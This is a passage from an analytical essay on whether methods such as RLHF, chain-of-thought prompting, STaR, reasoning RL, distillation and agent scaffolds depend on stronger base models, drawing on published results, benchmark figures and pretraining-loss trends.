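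Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw a similar reversal at Anthropic. When the models got each question without examples, training on human feedback lowered small models' scores on a set of seven benchmarks but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With examples in the prompt, the two large models scored about the same as before training.

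Chain-of-thought prompting involves no training. The prompt contains a few worked solutions, and the model imitates them by writing out its steps before answering. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared this with ordinary prompts that show only the answers. The table gives some of their results on the word problems of GSM8K for two families of Google models:

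| Model | Parameters | Ordinary prompt | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters, but their results don't support a single figure. On GSM8K, PaLM gained 20 points at 62 billion parameters, eight times the gain of the slightly larger LaMDA model. On MAWPS, an easier set of word problems, PaLM gained 4 points with only 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM lost 0.8 points on GSM8K, but the test has 1,319 problems, so that loss is only about one standard error and could be chance. The losses of the two small LaMDA models are too large to be chance.

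The last method, STaR, turns a model's own chains of thought into training data. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, repeated the following loop:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each training problem.
2. If the answer is wrong, the model sees the right one as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
3. The researchers keep only the reasoning that ended in a right answer, and fine-tune the original model on it.

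This raised the GSM8K score of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, from 3.1% to 10.7%. With GPT-2, an older model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, the loop failed to start, even on simple addition. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that the model must perform better than chance before the loop begins.

### Could the scoring rule create the threshold?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many apparent thresholds come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that an answer has L tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, then

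accuracy ≈ p^L

As models grow, p can rise smoothly while accuracy stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct the answer, is about L × (1 − p), so it improves as smoothly as p does.

The formula also distorts the gain from a method. In this made-up example, a method raises p by 0.05 for three models, and each answer has five tokens:

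| Base model | p without → with | Accuracy without → with | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.50 → 0.55 | 3% → 5% | 2 |
| Medium | 0.70 → 0.75 | 17% → 24% | 7 |
| Strong | 0.90 → 0.95 | 59% → 77% | 18 |

On a test with 100 problems, the weak model's gain would be indistinguishable from chance, so the method would seem to need a larger model even though it improves every model's tokens by the same amount.

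Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The sudden jumps disappeared when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, occurred under just two measures, exact match and multiple choice.

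However, some jumps remain on smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how checkpoints performed on two multiple-choice exams. The probability of the correct option, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and accuracy all began to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition with different random seeds. Their results fell into two clusters even on a continuous measure, the error on the worst token. Success near a threshold can therefore depend partly on chance, as Bansal and colleagues found when they applied RL to early checkpoints.

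*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to find jumps in BIG-Bench scores. The statistic divides the range of scores by a typical step between neighboring models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, which is too low to count as a jump. Strict scoring also often measures what users care about, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong.

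### Which thresholds survive the objection

The scoring rule can hide a small benefit, but it can't make a benefit look like harm. In Schaeffer's formula, accuracy always rises when p rises, so a method that slightly improved a small model's tokens would not lower its score. Instruction tuning, human feedback and chain-of-thought prompting all lowered the scores of some small models, so the formula can't fully explain these three cases, though the format of the test might.

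Bai and colleagues say that some of their results improve suddenly with model size because their multiple-choice questions listed the possible answers, which helped large models and hurt small ones. But they found the same reversal between small and large models on HumanEval, where a model writes short Python functions and a program runs them, so the question format can't be the whole explanation. It is still unclear whether the small models did worse because of their size. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and may have suited models of that size best. On HumanEval, the researchers also tuned the sampling settings for their largest models only.

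This training is mainly meant to make models more helpful to users, not to raise benchmark scores, and Aschenbrenner's example of a small model that matched a much larger one shows that it can. A small model can therefore become a better assistant while its benchmark scores fall. The threshold that Bai and colleagues found applies to the side effects of human feedback, so it doesn't show that the method needs a large model to work.

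The instruction-tuning results have a similar formatting problem. The tuned models' classification prompts listed the possible answers, whereas the untuned model in the main comparison received the prompts designed for GPT-3. The reversal between 8 and 68 billion parameters is too large to blame on strict scoring, but some of it may reflect how well models of different sizes handle listed options.

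Chain-of-thought prompting harms the smallest models partly because they fail to finish. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never reached an answer that the scoring program could read. The scoring rule more easily explains the steep rise at larger sizes, because GSM8K gives no credit for a solution with one mistake. Wei and colleagues read 45 of PaLM's wrong answers at 62 billion parameters and found that 18 were missing just one step. The largest PaLM got many of these problems right. *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022) likewise suggests that final-answer scoring overlooks gradual progress in the intermediate steps. It also suggests that the threshold may depend on the quality of the pretraining data, including how much code it contains, as well as on size. That might help explain why PaLM gained so much more than a LaMDA model of similar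 size.

The objection also fails for STaR, but for a different reason: strict scoring is part of the method. GPT-2 may have been getting many individual tokens right, but STaR discards every chain of thought that ends in a wrong answer, so there was nothing to train on. Likewise, in RL with verifiable rewards, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Smooth improvement in the base model can therefore produce a real threshold in how much RL improves it.

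Changing a method can change the minimum model size it needs. GPT-J at first solved less than 1% of two-digit additions, but it solved 32% after one round of training that included hints.

### Why RL for reasoning took off around 2024

The idea behind STaR was available in 2022, but reasoning models became prominent only with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. In *Lecture 5* of a course that accompanies his RLHF Book, Lambert gives three reasons why RL works now: tools and recipes are mature enough to make training reasonably stable, base models are good enough, and mathematics and code provide clear rewards. Several sources suggest that base models became good enough only around 2024.

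All three could be true, but they lead to different forecasts. If base models were the bottleneck, the next big method might also have to wait for better ones. If tooling or practice problems were, it might not. Researchers could separate them by replacing one ingredient at a time with its 2022 version:

| Experiment | If base models were the bottleneck | If tooling was | If checkable problems were |
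|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 base model, today's tooling and problems | Little gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| Today's base model and problems, 2022 tooling | Large gain | Little gain | Large gain |
| Today's base model and tooling, 2022 problems | Large gain | Large gain | Little gain |

More than one experiment might give little gain, which would mean that RL had been waiting for several things at once.

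The supply of checkable problems looks like the weakest explanation, at least in mathematics. GSM8K and the MATH competition problems have both been available since 2021. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) substantially improved a recent Qwen model with only about 8,000 problems of moderate difficulty. The supply of good practice problems may have mattered more for long software tasks.

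New algorithms don't seem to have been essential either. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an early open replication of R1, used simple rewards and what Lambert describes as vanilla PPO, an RL algorithm from 2017. The project only partly carries out the second experiment, because its developers had recent software and several years of other people's experience.

The evidence on base models varies by task. On grade-school problems, methods of this kind already had an effect in 2022. STaR multiplied GPT-J's odds of success on GSM8K by about 3.7, although the gain in percentage points was small. With a lucky random seed, RL also improved one of Bansal's early checkpoints on these problems, even though it had been pretrained with less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. So a shortage of compute cannot have kept RL from working on grade-school mathematics in 2022. The minimum Lambert describes is more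 plausible for competition mathematics or real software, where a weak model almost never succeeds.

None of these results replaces the first experiment in the table. GPT-J is free to download, so researchers could train it with current RL methods and see how much it improves.

### Two models of the same size

A base model can also become good enough for RL without becoming larger. Wang and colleagues applied the same RL training to two 3-billion-parameter base models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Qwen improved on easy and hard mathematics, and its answers gradually grew longer. Llama barely improved and got worse on GSM8K. It typically gave a final answer immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Someone who had tested only Llama might have concluded that 3 billion parameters are too few for RL to work.

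Wang and colleagues tested whether pretraining data caused the difference by giving Llama another 20 billion tokens of mid-training before RL. RL worked much better when those tokens came from MegaMath-Web-Pro, a carefully filtered collection of mathematical web pages. When they came from FineMath-4plus, another mathematical collection, RL helped only slightly and Llama kept repeating itself. The two versions had scored almost the same before RL, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown which one RL would improve more.

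They also compared three checkpoints from a longer run, taken after 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training. The last two scored similarly before RL, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint scored higher after it, which is one of the patterns that indicate a tailwind on any measure. The learning rate also fell during the run, which gave the later checkpoint an additional advantage. As in Bansal's experiment, the extra tokens were highly relevant to the test.

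For the final OctoThinker models, Wang and colleagues used 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, followed by 20 billion that included worked solutions. After RL, the 3-billion-parameter version trained on long solutions roughly matched Qwen. This mid-training moved the threshold a long way, but by the usual rule of thumb it took only about 4 × 10²¹ operations, a little over 1% of GPT-3's pretraining.

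Model size still made some difference. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on long solutions did slightly worse after RL than those trained on shorter ones, but at 3 billion it did better. Long solutions also made RL unstable at first. Wang and colleagues fixed this by changing the prompt and gradually raising the limit on answer length, so a failed run with the original settings would have been another false sign of a minimum model size.

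The result supports the methods-only view in one respect, since better data achieved what might otherwise have required a larger model. But much of that data came from larger models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded sample web pages to train the filter and rewrote the text that passed it, and many of the long solutions came from DeepSeek's reasoning models. Without those models, Wang and colleagues would have needed another source of good data.

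### Small models that learn from large ones

Distillation has lowered the size at which models can reason even further. In 2022, writing out a chain of thought made most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters worse at mathematics. Lambert describes several recent small models that reason well because they learned from stronger ones. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of R1. OpenThinker3-7B became strong at reasoning with no RL of its own, after training on 1.2 million examples that included reasoning written by QwQ-32B. For its small Qwen 3 models, Alibaba used a second stage in which the student wrote its own answers and was trained to bring its token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

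Distillation removes the minimum model size for the student but not for the teacher. The student can skip the hardest part of RL, which is finding a good answer. A small model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would learn very slowly from rewards, but it can learn from a teacher's solution immediately. The teacher had to find that solution, so it needed a base model strong enough for RL to work.

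As with Orca, the compute for such a model should include the teacher's. If QwQ-32B and a 7-billion-parameter student were pretrained on the same number of tokens, pretraining the teacher took about 4.6 times as much compute. A developer can use the same teacher for many students, so distillation may still be a very efficient use of compute.

During a pause in pretraining, developers could keep distilling existing teachers into small models, which could improve for years. But distillation would not give the strongest model a stronger teacher. The minimum size for students therefore matters most when forecasting what cheap models will be able to do, while a forecast of the most capable models depends on the minimum size for teachers.

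### RL without inherited reasoning

Web pages collected in recent years contain a lot of text written by AI models, including worked reasoning. Newer base models might respond well to RL because they have already learned the habits of earlier reasoning models from this text, in a kind of accidental distillation. If so, the success of RL since 2024 could be wrongly credited to better pretraining.

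Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, provides a useful check. The company pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens without using text generated by language models, and it tried to remove such text from the web pages it collected. It then added 3.55 trillion tokens of mid-training with more science, mathematics and code. The model was not trained on examples of reasoning before RL, and the company used no outputs from other developers' models.

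With RL from this starting point, scores kept rising over thousands of steps, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training. The finished model got 97.0% on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. A strong base model can therefore learn to reason through RL without first learning from another model's reasoning. Some AI-written text probably got past the filters, but it is unlikely to explain results this good.

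This rules out one rival explanation for the importance of base models but doesn't show how strong the base model has to be. MAI-Thinking-1 uses 35 billion of its about 1 trillion parameters for each token, and its pretraining and mid-training took more than 20 times as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. It also benefited from 2026 tooling and carefully chosen mid-training data.

Microsoft AI already has most of what it would need to look for the minimum model size at which RL works. It tests changes to its pretraining on a "ladder" of models with the same basic design, ranging from 365 million active parameters to about the size of the final model. It uses a range of sizes because improvements that look good at small scale often shrink as compute grows. Giving every model on the ladder the same data and the same RL would show the size at which RL starts to work and whether the gain keeps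 growing in larger models.

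## When stronger models help tool-use methods and when they replace them

Learning to use tools also seemed to require a minimum model size in 2023. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, gave GPT-J a handful of examples of each tool and let it produce its own training data:

1. The model reads ordinary web text and inserts possible tool calls.
2. A program runs each call and records the result.
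3. The program checks whether seeing the result makes the model better at predicting the words that follow. It discards calls that don't help enough.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the same text with the remaining calls included.

Suppose a web page says that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, "or 29%". A calculator call that returns 0.29 makes the next words much easier to predict, so the call stays in the training text. After training, a program pauses the model whenever it writes a call, runs the tool and inserts the result. On one set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored 14.8% with its tools switched off and 40.4% with them on.

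Schick and colleagues repeated the training with four smaller models. Below about 775 million parameters, tools made almost no difference, except for a Wikipedia search that was easy to use. Larger models were better both at answering without tools and at using them, so the gain from tools remained large even for the biggest model.

Toolformer made at most one call per question and could not pass the output of one tool to another. Today's agents learn longer sequences of calls through RL in simulated software environments, so nobody has to decide in advance which calls are useful. Each environment contains a copy of some software, a task and an automatic check. To fix the faulty date function, the model could open files, run code and edit the function as many times as needed before the final tests.

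Developers can make coding environments in bulk. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated process called SWE-rebench, which starts from 450,000 code changes that programmers proposed on GitHub. For each change, a program runs the project's tests before and after the change is applied. It accepts the task only if at least one test fails beforehand, every failing test passes afterwards, and nothing else breaks. This left 21,336 tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a similar number to train its V3.2 model.

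### How one method can look useless, decisive and minor

Suppose that an agent must get each of 20 steps right to complete a task. If it is 90% reliable at each step, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds 82% of the time. Now add a method that halves the chance of an error at every step, such as a scaffold that runs the tests after each edit so that the model can fix what it broke:

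| Reliability per step | Tasks completed without the method | With the method | Gain in points | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 4% | 4 | × 50 |
| 90% | 12% | 36% | 24 | × 4 |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 9 | × 2 |

The method does the same thing for all three models, but a researcher who tried it on the weakest would probably abandon it, one who tried it on the middle model would call it a breakthrough, and one who tried it on the strongest would see a modest improvement. Measured in percentage points, the gain grows from the weakest model to the middle one, then shrinks from the middle one to the strongest. Measured in odds, it shrinks at both steps.

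Halving a small error rate per step raises the completion rate from s to roughly √s, however many steps the task has. The gain, about √s − s, is largest when the method raises the completion rate from a quarter to a half. The same method can become important again when developers move to longer tasks. On tasks with 100 steps instead of 20, a model that is 99% reliable per step completes 37%, and halving its error rate raises this to 61%.

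Recent figures from OpenAI fit the shortcut surprisingly well. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October, while their completion rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The square roots of the March figures are 48% and 36%, close to the October figures, so the improvement at both lengths is about what halving the error rate per step would produce. We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from better base models, because post-training and scaffolds were changing too.

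Agents do better on real tasks than this arithmetic implies, because they can notice and correct mistakes. The October agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. If each of those tasks were simply two of the shorter ones in a row, they would have completed about 21%.

Tasks also differ in how hard they are for a given agent. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Apple computers. The best agent solved 85.2% of them at least once in four attempts and 58.6% all four times. If every task were equally hard, the first figure would imply a 38% success rate per attempt and the second would imply 87%. So the agent must solve some tasks reliably and almost always fail at others. A method that prevents occasional mistakes would do little for the tasks the agent rarely solves.

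### The same scaffold with later models

The arithmetic suggests why early agents were disappointing. In 2023, scaffolds such as AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop and let it choose its own subtasks, but they tended to repeat steps without making progress. Claude 2, the best model at the time on SWE-bench, solved 1.96% of the issues, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). SWE-agent, a scaffold with an interface designed for language models, later solved 12.5%.

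Later models did far better with scaffolds of the same kind. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results from a checked version of SWE-bench. A version of SWE-agent with added tools solved 49.0% of the tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down version, solved 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Opus 4.5.

This shows that a scaffold can keep working as models improve, but it doesn't fully test whether the scaffold's benefit changes with model strength, because it leaves out each model's score without the scaffold. The newer models also had better post-training, including more practice at this kind of work.

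The same results suggest that the choice of scaffold matters less than it used to. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds. With Opus 4 and 4.5, they ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and the minimal mini-SWE-agent came within a point of OpenHands, a full-featured framework. However, the lowest-scoring scaffold in the older group, the original SWE-agent, is missing from the newer one, so some of the narrowing may be because developers stopped using weak scaffolds.

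Scaffolds can also differ in which tasks they solve. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five of them on 300 software issues, all using GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, while the five together solved 184. *ReCreate* attributes the best scaffold's failure to solve the other 37 to its limits. But running that scaffold five times would probably have solved some of them too, since agents succeed partly by chance. A fair comparison would give the best scaffold as many attempts as all five together.

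### Scaffolds that better models made unnecessary

Noam Brown told Latent Space that he expects most scaffolds to be "washed away by scale". Before OpenAI had reasoning models, engineers built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to make it plan, check and revise. Reasoning models then did this on their own, and the old scaffolding often made their answers worse. Brown advises developers not to spend six months on a scaffold that the next model may not need.

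Chain-of-thought prompting has lost value for the same reason. Worked examples in the prompt helped the largest PaLM a lot, but they add little for a reasoning model, which writes out its steps without being asked. Comparing the prompt's effect on the two models would show a strongly negative interaction.

But in Brown's example, the scaffolds and prompts were replaced by reasoning training, which is another post-training method, so this interaction is not with pretraining. To test whether scale alone makes a scaffold unnecessary, we would have to compare base models of different scales with the same post-training. A company that stopped pretraining could still replace its scaffolds with better RL, so Brown's example is compatible with both the methods-only view and a tailwind.

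Brown also distinguishes between work that a better model replaces and work that complements the model. Someone who collects practice problems and rewards for a specialized task can reuse them to train the next model. A similar distinction applies to tools. Brown points out that no amount of thinking will reveal a person's date of birth if the model doesn't know it and can't look it up. Better models may no longer need a scaffold that tells them when to plan, but they will still need access to files, private data and current information.

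Some developers are already letting the model make decisions that the scaffold used to make. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold for agents that operate a computer. Most such scaffolds send the model a new screenshot after every step, but this one let the model decide when to request one. Scores did not fall for the two models tested this way, and more of the input could come from a cache, which makes it cheaper to process. The scaffold still has to provide the screenshots, but these two models did not need a rule about when to send them.

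### Strong models can still gain from a scaffold

If stronger models always needed less help, the choice of scaffold should affect their performance less. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted this before collecting any data. GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds each: a simple loop of thinking and acting, one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and one that wrote a complete plan before acting.

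The table shows the difference between the best and worst scaffold for three models from Anthropic, in percentage points, after removing attempts that an error in the company's software had spoiled:

| Model, from weakest to strongest | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |

The prediction held on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones, where Opus scored 56% with the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and reviewer. This is roughly what we would expect from the step arithmetic. Opus answered most of the easier questions correctly with any scaffold, so a method that prevents errors had more room to help on the harder ones.

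Haiku's large difference on the easier questions has another cause. Writing a complete plan first lowered its score to 22.6%, far below its scores with the other two scaffolds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, however, got its best score, 84.9%, with the same planning scaffold. This interaction between model and scaffold would appear on any measure. Haiku may have followed its own bad plans, but Starace did not establish the reason.

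In this experiment, the simple loop had different web tools from the other scaffolds, which may account for part of Opus's 28 points. Starace also left reasoning mode off for every model, which may have made explicit planning more useful. The result therefore doesn't contradict Brown's claim, which was about reasoning models. Ability was also not the only factor, since the difference on the harder questions was 17 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 6 for GPT-5.5.

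On ShellBench, a November 2026 benchmark, the scaffold likewise mattered more for stronger models. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the Pi scaffold but lost to it in Anthropic's Claude Code. One of Meta's models scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Models may work best in scaffolds that resemble the ones they were trained in. If so, a single scaffold can favor some models over others, just as a single RL recipe can.

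Zhou and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They started from agents that could only look at the screen, click and type. Their full scaffold also let the models run system commands and write short programs that combine commands with clicks. All eight models improved, but the strongest, GPT-6 Astra, gained 8.7 points, while GLM-5.3-Flash gained 35.2. For four of the models, they also tested a version with commands but without the programs:

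| Model | Screen control only | With commands | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7 | 65.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 57.7 |

These scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks. Most of the difference in gains comes from the commands, which added 5 points for Opus 5 but 23 and 26 for the models that were worst at using the screen. Those models could already program, so the commands let them use that skill instead of clicking through menus. The scaffold would presumably have done much less for a model that could neither click nor program. Since the eight models come from several companies and had different post-training, the pattern is better evidence about their particular strengths and weaknesses than about scale.

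In MacAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of the tasks in a scaffold called OpenClaw, compared with 39.2% using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The gain depended on OpenClaw's ready-made instructions for common tasks. On tasks with matching instructions, Claude scored 89.4% in OpenClaw, while a plain screenshot agent scored 55.9%. On tasks without them, the advantage disappeared, and most models did worse in OpenClaw than without it. The average gain therefore overstates how much OpenClaw would help with unfamiliar tasks.

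### Why computer use lagged behind coding

By 2025, models were good enough at programming to be useful every day, but they were still poor at operating ordinary software through the screen. In *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, Lee (2025) asked OpenAI's Operator to order 16 items from a grocery website. On the second attempt, Operator took more than 30 minutes and needed help several times, while Lee did the same job in less than four minutes.

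In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel asked why progress had been so slow. It is easy to check whether a grocery order arrived or a form went through, so lack of a check can't be the reason. His main answer is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point.

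RL may need hundreds of attempts at a difficult problem before one succeeds. For a coding task, a developer can copy the project a thousand times and delete the copies afterwards. But a thousand agents can't practice the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would block them, and each successful attempt would change the account and the stock for the next.

Developers can build clones of popular websites instead, but this takes a lot of work. Kourabi and Patel say a clone typically costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 300 clones would cost $6 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. The harder problem is probably building enough clones, in enough detail, to prepare a model for all the software people use. Coding didn't have this problem because programmers had already put hundreds of thousands of tasks and their tests online.

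This is good evidence for the methods-only view. The same strong base models were available for both kinds of work, and coding improved much sooner because it had better practice environments. But Dwarkesh Patel also mentions that pretraining data contains far less high-quality material about images and screens than about code, so these models may have been strong for programming but weak for computer use. In that case, RL would have had less to build on even with perfect clones, much as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment when a setting was missing from the pretraining data.

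Dwarkesh Patel expects the problem to persist for tasks that can't be simulated, such as running a business or winning a court case. A company can't replay the same trial a thousand times to find out which argument worked. More pretraining could make a model's first attempt more likely to succeed, but for RL to help much, the model would also have to learn from far fewer attempts than it needs now.

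### Has computer use caught up?

The best agents now outscore people on the short computer tasks in OSWorld. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that on the original benchmark of 369 tasks, the best model first scored 12.24%, compared with 72.36% for people, and that the best agents had passed 85% by July 2026. Writing code instead of clicking can't explain all of this gain, because Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026 using the screen alone.

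Long tasks are still difficult. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a harder test in which agents take more than 250 steps on average, up from fewer than 30, and most tasks involve several programs. People need about 1.6 hours for a typical task. When the test appeared in June, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. By late November, the best result listed by Steel.dev was 32.0%, apart from a 41.7% that Anthropic obtained with modified tasks and grading. The test changed in August, so these figures give only a rough idea of progress.

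A task on this benchmark takes about 318 tool calls. If every call had to succeed, an agent would need to be 99.6% reliable on each call to complete 32% of the tasks, and halving its error rate again would raise completion to about 57%. The real requirement is lower, but an agent that completes only a third of such long tasks could still be very good at individual steps.

The models released in the fall of 2026 suggest that computer use is now improving about as fast as coding. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

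| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Finding items on a screen | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | Long computer tasks | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on the command line | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |

Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on a set of professional computer tasks and 65.8% on a set of command-line tasks. The higher score doesn't mean that the model is better at command-line work, because each test's designers decide how hard to make it. A different choice of tasks could reverse the order, so we can't say exactly how far computer use is behind.

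The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, but the organizers said in July that agents were still worst at operating professional software. GPT-6 Astra, released later, may have reduced this weakness.

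The improvement fits Dwarkesh Patel's explanation, since it came as companies were buying and building practice environments. It also fits a tailwind, because base models were improving at the same time. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to advances in pretraining, RL and alignment, but doesn't separate their effects. It could do that by training GPT-4o, the original base for Operator, in today's computer-use environments. If GPT-4o came close to GPT-6 Astra, the main obstacle in 2025 would have been a lack of practice environments. If it remained far behind, the newer base model must have made those environments more useful.

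## Reading the record of frontier models since GPT-4

Outside researchers can't retrain the most capable models on a different base, so they have to work from what the leading companies publish. Pachocki's post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI released in November 2026, plots the log-perplexity of 13 base models on the same test text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives exact values for several models in the middle of the series.

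| Base model of | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.82 | 44.0% |
| The model behind OpenAI's 2026 mathematics results | about 0.76 | 46.8% |

The last column is e^(−L), where L is the log-perplexity. Small differences between models compound over a long text. For 100 tokens of real code, a model with L = 0.76 gives the whole passage a probability about 3 million times higher than a model with L = 0.91 does.

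In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The early slope makes progress look steadier than it was, because most of the decline before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5 had a lower log-perplexity than GPT-4, but GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was back near GPT-4's level.

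OpenAI therefore had something like the pause in pretraining described earlier, then restarted. If post-training gains depend on better base models, we might expect those gains to have slowed during the pause and picked up in 2026.

### Problems with the measurement

The test text is OpenAI's own code. Pachocki chose it because the company relies on it most, but a model can get better at predicting code without improving equally at everything else. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions that companies adjust the share of code in their training data, among other things. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, log-perplexity on this test would have fallen partly for that reason. Such a change could still help RL on programming tasks, since relevant text mattered more than size in the experiments with small models, but the drop in log-perplexity would be weaker evidence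 about RL on other tasks.

The test set is also small. Because every model predicts the same text, its size adds less noise to the comparisons than separate samples would, but the text may not represent code in general. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, which could happen if, for example, later models saw more code resembling OpenAI's during training.

A result from Microsoft makes that explanation less likely. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on the same test, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Unless Microsoft also trained on a lot of OpenAI's code, its model scored far below GPT-4's 0.91 without that advantage.

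The two companies' figures are comparable because their models use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer. Suppose an old tokenizer divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and a new one divides it into 950. A model with a total error of 900 on the passage scores 0.90 with the old tokenizer and 0.95 with the new one, although it predicts the text equally well. Suleyman suggests that companies may eventually have to report bits per byte, which divides the total error by the text's size in bytes instead of the number of tokens.

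OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If Pachocki's figures don't correct for this, they may understate how much better GPT-4o's base model was than GPT-4's, and part of the apparent pause would be pretraining progress that the figures missed. If GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all use the same tokenizer, the change can't explain why they score so similarly.

The size of the 2026 improvement also depends on the lowest score any model could reach. If a perfect model would score 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable error. If it would score 0.3, the same change removed only about a quarter. Because the chart plots models by date, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of scaling from that of better pretraining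 methods.

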